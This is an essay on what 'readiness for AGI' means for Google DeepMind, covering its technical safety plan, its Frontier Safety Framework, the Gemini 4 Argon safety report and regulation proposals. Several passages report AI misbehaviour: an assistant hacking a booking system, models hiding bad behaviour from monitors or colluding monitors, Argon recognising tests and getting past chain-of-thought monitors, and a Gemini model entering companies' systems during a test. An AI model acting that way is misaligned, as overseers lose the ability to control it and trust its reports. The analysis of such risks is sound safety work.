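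Continuity in this sense does not guarantee much time to adapt. If automated research compressed ten years of effort into one, AI abilities could grow smoothly relative to that effort and still change enormously between two elections. A laboratory might keep up by giving AI systems more of the safety work, as Shah and colleagues suggest, but it is much less clear how a parliament or a school system would. A technical plan could therefore succeed even as AI advanced too quickly for the rest of society to adapt.

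The assumption about current methods matters most to Hassabis's forecast. Shah and colleagues concede that much of their plan would no longer be appropriate if a new approach replaced today's. Hassabis thought AGI probably still needed several advances, including continual learning. That ability is closely related to a risk the researchers call "goal drift", in which a system could change its aims as it learned and so undo safety measures instilled in training. They left this problem for later because the models of early 2025 were too weak at learning while in use for it to seem urgent. That judgment needs rechecking with each new generation of models.

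The plan also fits the company's definition of AGI better than it fits Hassabis's. In discussing superintelligence, Shah and colleagues say their approach does not address on-the-spot learning strong enough to produce new concepts, and they note in passing that humans can do this. A system that passed Hassabis's Einstein test might well have this ability, which the plan leaves to future research.

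### Four areas of risk

Shah and colleagues sort risks into four groups by the kind of remedy they need. In misuse, a user deliberately gets the system to do harm, such as attacking a power station's computers. In misalignment, the system knowingly acts against its developer's intentions. Dragan and colleagues gave the mild example of an assistant that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the booking system to take seats that other people already have. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee, such as overloading a transmission line because it did not know the line needed repair. Structural risks arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented the harm.

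"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" concentrates on misuse and misalignment. According to the paper, ordinary engineering practices such as testing and gradual release work well against mistakes. It excludes structural risks because each one needs its own remedy, and many call for new norms or institutions that an AI developer cannot create alone.

One risk the paper excludes is the gradual loss of human influence. The first *International AI Safety Report*, from 2025, called a version of this "passive" loss of control. For example, hundreds of companies might each hand decisions to an obedient AI system because their competitors had done so, until people could no longer take back control of those decisions. None of the paper's defences would have stopped this, because no user would have meant any harm and every system would have followed its instructions.

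This limits what anyone can conclude about society from the paper. If all its methods worked, developers would control their systems and criminals would find it hard to misuse them, but workers could still lose their jobs faster than governments could respond, and states could still race each other. Technical safety is only one necessary part of the readiness Hassabis describes. Shah and colleagues similarly call governance "equally if not more important" than the technical work.

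They also leave society to decide how bad an outcome must be to count as severe harm, because they think the answer should depend on how much risk society will tolerate. A society that has not discussed the question can't tell developers whether their safeguards are good enough.

### Keeping dangerous abilities from bad actors

Shah and colleagues propose several layers of defence against misuse. Developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use with automated classifiers that flag suspicious exchanges, and give the most dangerous abilities only to vetted users. They also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, because a thief could use them to strip out the refusals. Removing the dangerous knowledge altogether would be simpler, but researchers had not found a reliable way to do so by April 2025, and it might also damage useful abilities.

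Another layer lies outside the model. Under the heading "societal readiness", Shah and colleagues suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences, for instance by repairing software flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers can exploit them. Here the phrase means that an attack would do less damage if the other layers failed, which is much narrower than its meaning in Hassabis's warning.

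The developer then has to argue that these measures are enough by making a "safety case", a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. For misuse, the developer can show that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm or, if it has that ability, that a well-equipped red team failed to access it. The testers should have advantages over real attackers, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for having less time. The argument from inability is stronger because it does not depend on the testers' skill, but it stops holding as models improve.

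### Controlling a system that works against its developers

Developers have two lines of defence against misalignment. They first try to train a system whose goals match their own, and then prepare in case they have failed.

Training depends on telling good answers from bad ones, which becomes difficult once a system knows more than its supervisor. Dragan and colleagues cite Move 37, a move by the laboratory's Go program AlphaGo that even expert players did not at first recognise as good. Shah and colleagues' main answer is "amplified oversight", in which AI systems help people to judge AI systems. In one version, two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and each is rewarded for exposing flaws in the other's output. The judge only has to recognise a subtle error once the other copy has explained it, instead of finding it unaided. The method reduces hard questions to simple ones,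 but it can still fail if people are biased on even the simple ones. Developers must also train the model on a wide enough range of situations, because it could otherwise behave well in training and badly elsewhere.

In the second line of defence, the developer treats the model like an employee it does not trust. The developer limits which tools and files the model can reach, runs it in a sealed environment and logs what it does. A monitoring system that uses little computing power checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one. Shah and colleagues warn against casually using the monitor's verdicts for training, since the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. If the monitor is itself an AI system, it might also be misaligned and let the model's actions pass. In September 2026 Google confirmed that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems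 during a test.

The difference between these defences matters once AI starts to do safety research. An aligned system would try its best to make its successor safe. Close guarding might keep a misaligned system from doing serious damage, but the system could still do poor or subtly sabotaged research that people would struggle to check. Confinement would therefore not be enough for Hassabis's guardrails against self-improving systems, which would need the training to succeed.

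Shah and colleagues list four ways to argue that a system is under control. The developer might show that the system could not do severe harm even if it tried. They thought this argument suited the models of early 2025 but was likely to "stop applying soon". The developer might instead show that monitoring would catch harmful acts in time. It might argue that its training gave the system the right goals, although it is unclear how to show that training covered every situation the system will meet. Or the developer might understand the finished system well enough to certify it without checking every input.

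That last argument would come closest to what Hassabis means by interpreting and controlling a system, but the researchers said they were far from being able to make it. They said interpretability, the study of how a model works inside, was not yet advanced enough to detect a system that only pretends to be aligned. By its own account, the laboratory did not meet one of Hassabis's requirements in the month he stated them.

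### How the Frontier Safety Framework turns readiness into a test

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the latest version of which is 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, sets out the company's rules for its current models. The rules start with a description of a dangerous ability and end with a decision about release.

The company first identifies how a model could contribute to severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so, which it calls a critical capability level. Each of the five levels has a recommended standard of security for the model's weights, on a scale adapted from the research organisation RAND. Security level 2+ adds protection against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups, and security level 4 is the strictest the company recommends.

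| Area | What a model at the critical level does | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Cyber attacks | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
| Harmful manipulation (exploratory) | Substantially changes beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, adding expected harm on a severe scale | 2+ |
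| Acceleration of AI research | Has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | 3 |
| Automation of AI research | Can fully do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | 4 |

Before it first releases a new frontier model, the company runs "early warning evaluations" to see how close the model is to each critical level. It gives the model tools and extra computing time, because an attacker might do the same. The company sets an "alert threshold" below each critical level, so that a model should reach the threshold before it becomes dangerous. For the research levels, the company can also look at how much its own work has sped up, since it doesn't expect outsiders to try harder at this than it does.

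When a model reaches an alert threshold, the company examines it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually means stronger safeguards. If the model has reached the critical level, the company must also write a safety case, and an internal "governance function" then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For misuse, the release safeguards are required only before the model is released outside the company. For the research levels, they are also required before high-risk internal use. Neither requirement stops further development. The company must also secure the model's weights during development, although it may decide that security below the recommended level is adequate.

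The decision to release a model is more flexible than the word "threshold" suggests. When judging acceptable risk, the company may consider whether other developers already offer similarly capable models with weaker safeguards, since Google's release would then add little danger. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but if every developer followed it, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Google DeepMind also admits that because the science is immature, its assessments will "often involve some level of subjective analysis". Its rule for releasing models therefore reflects Hassabis's point about unquantified risk.

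The company's recommended security levels also depend partly on society being ready. The company thinks models with dangerous cyber abilities probably don't warrant stronger protection, partly because automated defences and "social adaptation" could limit the damage from a theft. It also counts on social defences against manipulation. Those judgements concern models that fall short of AGI, so they don't contradict Hassabis's doubt that society is ready for AGI. But if society adapts more slowly than the company expects, its recommended security levels are too low.

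Google DeepMind published the original framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025 before the April 2026 version. The original covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research, according to AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a summary in an archive of AI policy documents. The February 2025 version added an approach to deceptive alignment, in which a system deliberately evades its developers' controls. By November 2025, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, the company also tested for harmful manipulation and covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones.

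Version 3.1 introduced lower "tracked capability levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. A model reaches one of these levels when it has enough situational awareness and ability to evade basic oversight that, without extra safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that it would significantly undermine human control. The company must then periodically assess the danger, including from its own internal use of the model. This level is the closest the framework comes to testing whether people can stay in control. It covers whether a model is able to escape control, while a separate judgement about the model's "propensities" covers whether it would try.

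### The cyber threshold in 2026

A model reaches the cyber level, for example, if it helps attackers enough to raise expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. A benchmark score is not enough to decide this, because someone also has to judge how much a model's skill at finding software flaws would help a real attacker, and what the attacker would do with it.

In February 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, an analysis of the document Google published about the model. Under the framework, that result calls for a closer look and a response plan but does not require a safety case. ConductAtlas reports that safeguards remained active. The alert worked as intended, since it came while the company still judged the model to be below the critical level.

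Gemini 4 Argon followed on 30 September. According to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet*, Google had trained it to find, confirm and repair serious software vulnerabilities on its own, and at first gave it only to a group of trusted cyber defenders, without its cyber guardrails. Before widening access, Google wanted to strengthen its defences against misuse and prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It also wanted better monitoring for misalignment and more secure sealed environments.

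This is the access restriction that Shah and colleagues recommended. It also puts their idea of societal readiness into practice, because it gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have the same tool. The list of unfinished work covers both worries Hassabis described in 2025. By Google's own account, its safeguards were not yet good enough for the model's general release, even though nobody at the company was calling it AGI. Google still intended to offer Argon to developers, businesses and consumers "as soon as possible", according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*.

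Google published the safety evidence about two weeks later. On 13 October, Dragan and Popa, who had both worked on the April 2025 paper, presented the company's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026). The full assessment, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), includes independent testing. Its chapter on weapons has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms on them.

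In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) reviewed all 217 pages and noted that Google could not rule out that the model had reached various thresholds. This is a weaker statement than saying the model had reached them, but a developer that cannot rule out a dangerous ability can no longer argue that its model is safe because it lacks that ability, and has to rely on its safeguards. Shah and colleagues had predicted this change eighteen months earlier.

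Two of Mowshowitz's other findings affect how far those safeguards can be trusted. Argon recognised tests as tests much more often than earlier models did, although he saw mixed evidence on how much this affected the results. Its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers, was readable by default, which helps monitors. But when Argon had a motive, it could often get past monitors that read this reasoning, though doing so made it perform worse on hard tasks. This drop in performance offers some protection for now, because the most dangerous projects are likely to be hard, but it could shrink as models improve.

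Mowshowitz did not find Argon alarming overall. He thought it fairly well behaved in everyday use and rated its resistance to prompt injection as world class. He was more critical of the report. He often found scores in it and "had no way to tell what they meant", and he objected that its comparisons switched between older models so that Argon always came out ahead. If an experienced outside reader can't interpret the scores, they do little to quantify the risk for anyone else.

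### How much outsiders can check

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, compares developers in its AI Safety Index, partly on what they publish about tests for dangerous abilities. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the July 2025 evidence sheet, rated Google DeepMind's account of its weapons tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro as "moderate" in detail. Fortune reported that Google had released that model in March without a model card. The Institute credited Google with numerical results, comparisons with other AI systems and with people, and a verdict under its own framework.

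Anthropic's report on Claude 4 Opus, which covered more than ten evaluations, earned a "high" rating. The evaluations included a trial of how much the model helped people acquire biological weapons, which comes closer to measuring real danger than a knowledge test does. The Institute found no such tests from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The ratings measure how much a company discloses, and a company could publish excellent reports on a model it could not control. Without the reports, however, outsiders cannot tell whether it controls the model.

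Disclosure has improved since then, at least in volume, and the remaining weakness is who decides whether to release a model. The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, judged the April 2026 version better overall than its predecessor, mainly because of the new tracked levels and the stricter security standard. It called the new governance section thin and criticised the company for still relying on internal judgement. The section is a single paragraph that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews but names no person or committee with the power to block a release.

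When Google DeepMind (2025) announced the February 2025 version, it wrote that choosing the right thresholds and safeguards for AGI would require "the input of broader society, including governments". Version 3.1 gives neither governments nor the wider public any power over these decisions. The company "aims" to share relevant information with the appropriate authorities if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety.

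## Readiness as common rules between countries and companies

In April 2025, Perrigo asked Hassabis what kept him up at night. Hassabis mentioned international standards and cooperation before control, probably because Google's safety rules bind only Google.

### What the standards would cover

Earlier in the interview, Hassabis told Perrigo that the standards should cover how developers build AI systems, what designs and goals they give them, and how people deploy and use them. Rules on deployment would resemble those for cars or medicines, which governments have long experience with. Rules on building would be more intrusive, because inspectors would have to see a model while a company was still training it. Rules on goals would be the hardest to write. Countries would have to agree on what goals a system should have, and nobody yet has a reliable way to check a model's goals.

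He thought national rules would not be enough because a system can spread around the world no matter where it was built. A state can keep a dangerous product off its own market, but an attacker abroad can still use that product against it. In February 2025, he had given another reason, reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards*. He said the rules had to be international because "otherwise you'll get nations competing". An agreement among the few countries that have frontier developers, chiefly the United States and China, would relieve much of the competition. Stopping the spread of harm would take many more countries, since an attacker can work from anywhere.

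He had no specific plan at the time, and told Axios that the world seemed to find such agreements very difficult, citing climate change as a discouraging precedent. In June 2025, at the South by Southwest festival in London, he again called cooperation necessary but "difficult", according to The Star's *Google Deepmind CEO says global AI cooperation ‘difficult’* (2025). He asked for "smart, adaptable regulation" that could change with the technology. Digital Watch's *Google DeepMind chief urges smarter AI regulation* reports that he said in the same talk that meaningful governance required global collaboration.

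The United States opposed that idea in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in Delhi. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the American delegation, warned against "bureaucracies and centralised control", according to a BBC report that MyJoyOnline republished. Hassabis told the BBC that regulators were struggling to keep up. Malay Mail's *Google’s AI boss calls for urgent research into threats* (2026) reports that, asked whether he could slow down to give specialists more time, he replied that his company was only one participant among many. If so, one careful company cannot meet this criterion alone.

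Three months later, at Stanford, he argued for more international coordination on regulation within the next five to ten years, according to The Stanford Daily's *Google DeepMind CEO warns AI is at “species-level transition”* (2026). In the same conversation, he forecast AGI for 2030, plus or minus a year. Taken literally, this means coordination could arrive after AGI. But the newspaper was paraphrasing, and he may have meant only that coordination would matter throughout the decade. McDowell reports that he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories and wanted regulation to be "fleet-footed" enough to keep pace.

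### The essay of July 2026

On 14 July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States set up a body to test the most capable AI models before release. He had spent months presenting the idea privately to the Trump administration, the heads of other laboratories and European officials, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He wanted the body running before the end of the year.

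In 2025 he had favoured rules that were international from the start. Under the plan, one country would begin and, he hoped, others would build shared standards on its work. This change looks like a concession to politics, because an administration that rejects global governance might still accept an American body, especially one that other countries would have to take into account.

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it and approves its rules. FINRA can fine brokers or bar them from the industry because federal law obliges nearly every firm that trades for the public to join. Hassabis wanted to avoid both pure self-regulation and a traditional government agency, which he thought would lack speed and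 resources, according to CzechCrunch's *Vytvořili jsme zázračný způsob, jak přimět myslet písek*.

The new body would write the tests, working with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on those that concern national security. It would test for dangerous abilities in cyber attacks and biology, and for agents that deceive people or try to get around their guardrails. It would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would consult the frontier laboratories, so the companies would know a good deal about the tests. Later it would write secret tests so that developers could not train their models to pass them. Secrecy would not help with a model that recognises when it is being tested, as Gemini 4 Argon often did.

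Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board. These members would include winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and would serve with representatives of industry, government and open-source developers. He does not say who would appoint them. Including Turing Award winners would not settle the hardest decisions, because they disagree about whether AI would escape human control, as Hassabis had told Perrigo.

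Most of the body's money would come from the industry. The body would need a lot of it to attract first-rate researchers and buy enough computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis gives no budget and does not explain how the companies would split the cost. FINRA spreads its costs over more than 3,000 firms, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so the body could be seriously damaged if even one stopped paying.

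A failed test might have no consequences at first. Laboratories would submit their models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". This sets no minimum, so a company could submit a model two days before launch and still be taking part. Hassabis does not say whether the body would publish a bad result or could ask for a delay. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", he writes, a pass could become a condition for deploying a frontier model in the US market. He does not say who would decide that the tests were good enough, what score would count as a pass, or whether a company could appeal. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories if it thought one necessary.

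A compulsory pass would probably need an act of Congress, or at least a clear delegation of power from a federal agency. FINRA has already faced a similar problem. In 2024, after the brokerage firm Alpine Securities sued, a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling the firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision. A private AI regulator that blocked a product worth billions could expect a similar lawsuit.

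### Objections to a regulator that the industry pays for

Companies could end up controlling the body they fund. They would help write its first tests, and it would hire from the same small pool of researchers as the laboratories. FINRA's record gives some grounds for concern. It and its predecessor examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without uncovering his fraud, although he ran the fraud through an advisory business largely outside their authority.

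Hassabis could reply that an independent majority, federal oversight and secret tests would all limit the companies' influence. He would also exempt every model below the frontier, including those of start-ups and universities. This exemption deals well with the fear that large companies would use regulation to burden smaller rivals, but it does not stop them from pressing for easy tests.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency that could block unsafe models, similar to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. According to Axios, he and Hassabis differed mainly over who should hold the authority. Hassabis's objection that an agency would be slow and poorly equipped is reasonable, since government pay can't compete with what AI companies offer. But a public agency can also take money from industry. The Food and Drug Administration collects fees from drug companies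 to pay for reviewing their products, and Congress can still question it.

A test before release may also come too late. Some of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while developers were still testing their models, according to NDTV's *AI Could Cause Major Security Incidents In 2 Years*, so a test just before release would not have prevented them. *Demis Hassabis Google DeepMind The Podcast*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called Hassabis's earlier attitude to regulation "sit tight and assess" and argued that governments could already license large training runs. In October Hassabis suggested that developers should probably first test new models in sealed environments with no internet connection. That would address the risk during testing, but it is not in the essay.

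Common rules are even harder to apply to open models. Hassabis told Axios in July that within 18 months, or by January 2028, open-source models could have today's cyber abilities and far more dangerous biological and nuclear ones, beyond any government's control. His framework could apply to models from any country, open or closed, but exclusion from the American market would hurt a foreign company that sells subscriptions much more than one that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. Adnkronos' *AI* reports that Hassabis hopes foreign developers will choose to take part, and he told Axios that the "frontier" label would carry prestige. Prestige may attract a company that wants customers, but a government that sees open models as a strategic advantage has little reason to care about it. For open models, the plan therefore still depends on the international agreement that Hassabis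 found hard to imagine in 2025.

### "Wrong regulation is worse than no regulation"

In October 2026 Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation". According to the Chinese news outlet The Paper, he argued that lawmakers who rush to act before they understand a technology will almost inevitably get it wrong. The Free Press Journal saw a tension between this view and his remarks in Dublin about a week earlier.

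On 14 October, Hassabis urged companies and governments to improve security and called the year's hacking incidents "early warning shots" from systems that "aren't that powerful yet". The Indian Express' *Google Deepmind’s Hassabis calls AI hacks ‘early warning shots’* (2026) adds that he thought the world would eventually need some sort of international standards body, with a certification process that was "proportionate with the risks" and could change quickly. The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026) reports that he also asked for a balance between regulation and opportunity.

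The two positions are compatible, since someone can want security work and testing to start at once while opposing a detailed statute that would write today's guesses into law. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Better algorithms could make that figure a poor guide to danger. The European Commission can revise it, but a law without that flexibility would become outdated.

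But Hassabis also thinks understanding is falling behind the technology, a complaint he repeated in the July essay. If legislation has to wait until people understand the technology, and the gap keeps growing, the right time to legislate may not come before AGI does. His essay suggests a way out. He would make testing compulsory once the tests had been shown to work, which requires less than understanding the models. Even then, lawmakers would have to act while much remains unknown, and they could cite his October remark as a reason to refuse.

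The remark is also too strong as a generalization, because whether a flawed rule is worse than none depends on how flawed it is and what would happen without it. Parliaments can amend a bad law, with some difficulty, but nobody can undo the kind of accident Hassabis had in mind when he told Perrigo that dealing with AI's dangers after the fact could be extremely risky. By contrast, Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, called urgently for new laws at the same Dublin summit and said some companies needed to get over their "allergy" to regulation.

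### Google's positions on actual laws

Axios described the July essay as a personal manifesto. Hassabis signed it with his title, but it did not commit Google to anything. Google's record on specific laws is a better guide to which rules it will accept.

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over severe harm. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, partly because it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how risky their uses were. The final stage of Hassabis's plan is stricter than SB 1047 in requiring models to pass an outside test before release. His plan is also more lenient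 in some ways, since it creates no new liability and would give the industry seats on the regulator's board.

California's next attempt, SB 53, was less demanding. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Newsom signed it in September 2025. Anthropic had endorsed the bill, but Google had not, and Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose backers include Google, had criticised it. Google DeepMind was already publishing a safety framework, so the main duty would have required little extra work.

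In its March 2025 comments on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google asked for federal law to override, or pre-empt, the patchwork of state rules on frontier AI. This follows the same logic as Hassabis's case for international standards, since a model that people use everywhere is poorly suited to fifty sets of requirements. But pre-emption would create common rules only if Congress replaced the state laws, and would otherwise leave fewer rules than before.

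Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in the summer of 2025, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models must assess the risks of cyber attacks, weapons and losing control of the model. When Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, announced the decision to sign, he complained that the Act and the code risked slowing AI development in Europe. He objected in particular to anything that might delay approvals or expose trade secrets.

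Google thus opposed a demanding bill while it could still be stopped, and signed a demanding code once the law behind it had passed. This behavior could come from a sincere desire for uniform rules or simply from a desire for fewer rules. The best evidence that Google wanted fewer rules is that it did not support SB 53, even though doing so would have required little of the company.

### The rules in late 2026

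The EU has come closest to enforceable common rules. In August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model, fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover and, in serious cases, order the model's withdrawal from the market. For Alphabet, the largest fine would exceed $10 billion. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said in Dublin that it had sent all the major AI companies questions about their safety and security measures, according to NDTV. She thought competition was leaving them too little time for testing. The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026) reports her warning that hacking and "rogue AI" undermine trust in the technology. Requests for information are the mildest of the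 Commission's new powers, so they are little evidence of how it would use the stronger ones.

Europe's rules apply to any company that sells there, wherever it is based, which gives them some of the international reach that Hassabis wants. But most frontier developers are American or Chinese, and one of them could keep a model out of Europe if compliance cost too much. Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, said in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026) that regulation was urgent but that Europe would have to follow America's lead.

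The American approach in 2026 has been improvised. In June the government froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight with an export-control order, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without any established procedure, according to Axios. Hassabis called this "a bit of a wake-up call". On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). No court can enforce the accord, but it brings the leading American companies into one arrangement, which is progress on the cooperation between companies that Hassabis asked for. It does not create the testing body he proposed, and an auditor that a company hires itself is less independent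 than the board he described.

Four days earlier, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States had announced a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for the two countries to report AI incidents to each other. Axios described the talks in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Agreement between these two countries would do most to relieve the competition Hassabis described in 2025. In February of that year, he could point to no comparable arrangement. But the dialogue sets no standards, and the governments haven't agreed on limits for either country's developers.

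Rules on deployment have come closest to what Hassabis described to Perrigo. The EU also requires developers to document how they build their models, and requires those with the most capable models to assess the risk of losing control of them. No two countries have agreed on what goals an AI system should have.

### How long a law takes

The history of the EU's AI Act gives an idea of how early a government would have to start. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 and gained its powers over general-purpose models five years and three months later, in August 2026. In October 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years, which means between October 2028 and October 2029. The table applies the EU's pace to a hypothetical law proposed in October 2026.

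| Step | EU AI Act | Time since proposal | Same step for a law proposed in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 | – | October 2026 |
| Political agreement | December 2023 | 2 years 8 months | June 2029 |
| Entry into force | August 2024 | 3 years 3 months | January 2030 |
| Duties for general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 4 years 3 months | January 2031 |
| Enforcement against their developers begins | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | January 2032 |

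On this schedule, a law proposed in October 2026 would still be under negotiation in October 2028, and enforcement could begin more than two years after the latest date in Hassabis's forecast. For enforcement to begin by October 2028, legislators would have had to propose the law in July 2023. Whether this pace is too slow depends heavily on the forecast. When Hassabis spoke to Perrigo in April 2025, he expected AGI between 2030 and 2035, and a law proposed that month would have reached enforcement in July 2030, near the start of his range.

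The comparison is somewhat unfair to the EU. The original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations, largely in response to ChatGPT. The EU also deliberately gave companies time to prepare. A narrower law could move faster, as California's SB 53 did. A state senator introduced it in January 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. At that speed, a law proposed in October 2026 would apply a year before the earliest date in Hassabis's forecast. But SB 53 mainly requires companies to disclose what they are doing, and a law that could keep a model off the market would probably meet more resistance. SB 53 is also a state law on frontier AI, the kind that Google asked the federal government to override.

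## Readiness as economic and public preparation

An accountant could still lose her job to an AI system that is safe and follows common rules. Hassabis and Legg both expect AGI to change how people earn a living, and both have said that too few people are working out what should happen then. They have been less specific about this than about safety or standards, and their remarks mix several kinds of preparation that a society could make separately.

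### Four conditions in the leaders' remarks

Hassabis told Perrigo in April 2025 that he expected AI to change work in stages. AI agents would first take over mundane work while people managed them, and he expected better and more fulfilling jobs overall, as with earlier technologies. He thought AGI would be different because it could do so many things itself. Societies would then have to find a way to share the gains "fairly and widely around the world", and even then people would still need meaning and purpose. He wanted "great new philosophers" to work on this and said people would need "a new philosophy of how to live".

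In Google DeepMind's December 2025 podcast, Legg described the present economy as one in which people contribute mental and physical labour and get access to resources in return. He said this system "may not work the same anymore" after AGI. He expects the economy to produce far more, so he thinks the difficulty is how to distribute the output. He also wanted every department of the Russell Group universities to study what AGI would change.

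These remarks contain four conditions.

| Condition | What would show that a society had met it | Test or deadline from the leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Public understanding | Most people can judge roughly what current systems can do and know which decisions AGI would force | None |
| Expert study | Economists, lawyers, doctors and others have published analyses that governments and professions use | Every university department should take part; Legg expected AGI within ten years |
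| Sharing the gains | Laws and a source of revenue that would support households if wages fell | None |
| Purpose without work | People without paid work are about as satisfied with their lives as people with the same income who have it | None |

A country could meet one of these conditions and fail the others. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from oil money since 1982, and the program did not depend on public understanding of petroleum geology. A well-informed public could still argue for decades about who should pay.

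Legg's request to the universities is the easiest to check, because somebody could count the departments at the Russell Group's 24 universities that have done the work. Hassabis told Fry in the same month that five to ten years was not long to build institutions that could handle AGI, according to *The Future of Intelligence with Demis Hassabis (Co-founder and CEO of DeepMind)* (2025), StationLM's transcript of the laboratory's podcast. He did not say which institutions he meant, and the only deadline either man gave was, in effect, the arrival of AGI.

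### Ten times the Industrial Revolution

Hassabis usually compares the scale of the change to the Industrial Revolution. He told Fry that AGI would probably be ten times bigger and happen ten times faster, over about a decade instead of a century. The Decoder reported that he made the same comparison on *20VC* in spring 2026. He repeated it in his July 2026 essay, qualified with "perhaps", according to Exame's *Abundância ou catástrofe?* (2026).

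He does not say what would be ten times bigger. The Industrial Revolution roughly doubled Britain's output per person in a century, which is growth of about 0.7 percent a year. If AGI produced ten times that percentage gain in a decade, output per person would rise elevenfold, or about 27 percent a year. If "ten times" means ten doublings, it would rise about a thousandfold, doubling every year. No large economy has sustained either rate for a decade, and the two readings are so far apart that the comparison works only as a rough expression of scale.

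The claim about speed is clearer and matters more for readiness. Over a century, which is more than two working lives, much of the adjustment to industry could happen as children took different jobs from their parents. If the change took a decade, about a quarter of a working life, the same people would have to change occupation, perhaps more than once.

Hassabis told Fry that industrialisation displaced different parts of the workforce at different times, and that people needed new organisations, such as unions, to restore the balance. He also credited it with modern medicine and lower child mortality, and thought nobody would want to return to life before it. He hoped societies could use this history to reduce the disruption earlier this time.

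But people created those organisations after the harm was obvious. Britain gave trade unions full legal recognition in 1871, a century after Richard Arkwright built his first water-powered cotton mill. At ten times the speed, an equivalent delay would last the whole decade, and a law that took as long as the EU's AI Act would take up half of it.

### What the public and the experts know

Legg thinks many ordinary people are ahead of the experts because they judge AI by what it does for them. Hassabis also thinks people learn about AI by using it. He told Fry that the public could already try systems only a couple of months behind the most advanced ones, and he hoped that people who felt the technology getting stronger would make governments pay attention.

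Using a chatbot teaches people what it can do, but not what would happen to their pensions if wages stopped growing. Polls mostly measure people's feelings about AI rather than their understanding of it. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Many people are evidently paying attention, but they may be worried about the wrong thing. To measure understanding, a poll would have to ask people whether a current model could do a particular task and then check their answers.

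Hassabis has complained more often about economists. He told Fry that he was "pretty surprised" by how little research and discussion there was, and he made the same complaint to Axios in May 2026. On 13 July, more than 200 economists and industry leaders declared that AI would change the world as industrialization had centuries earlier, Exame reports. Their statement makes it harder to say that economists as a group are ignoring the subject. However, signing a statement takes much less work than producing a tax model, and Hassabis had complained to Perrigo about a lack of serious work.

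### What Google DeepMind has done itself

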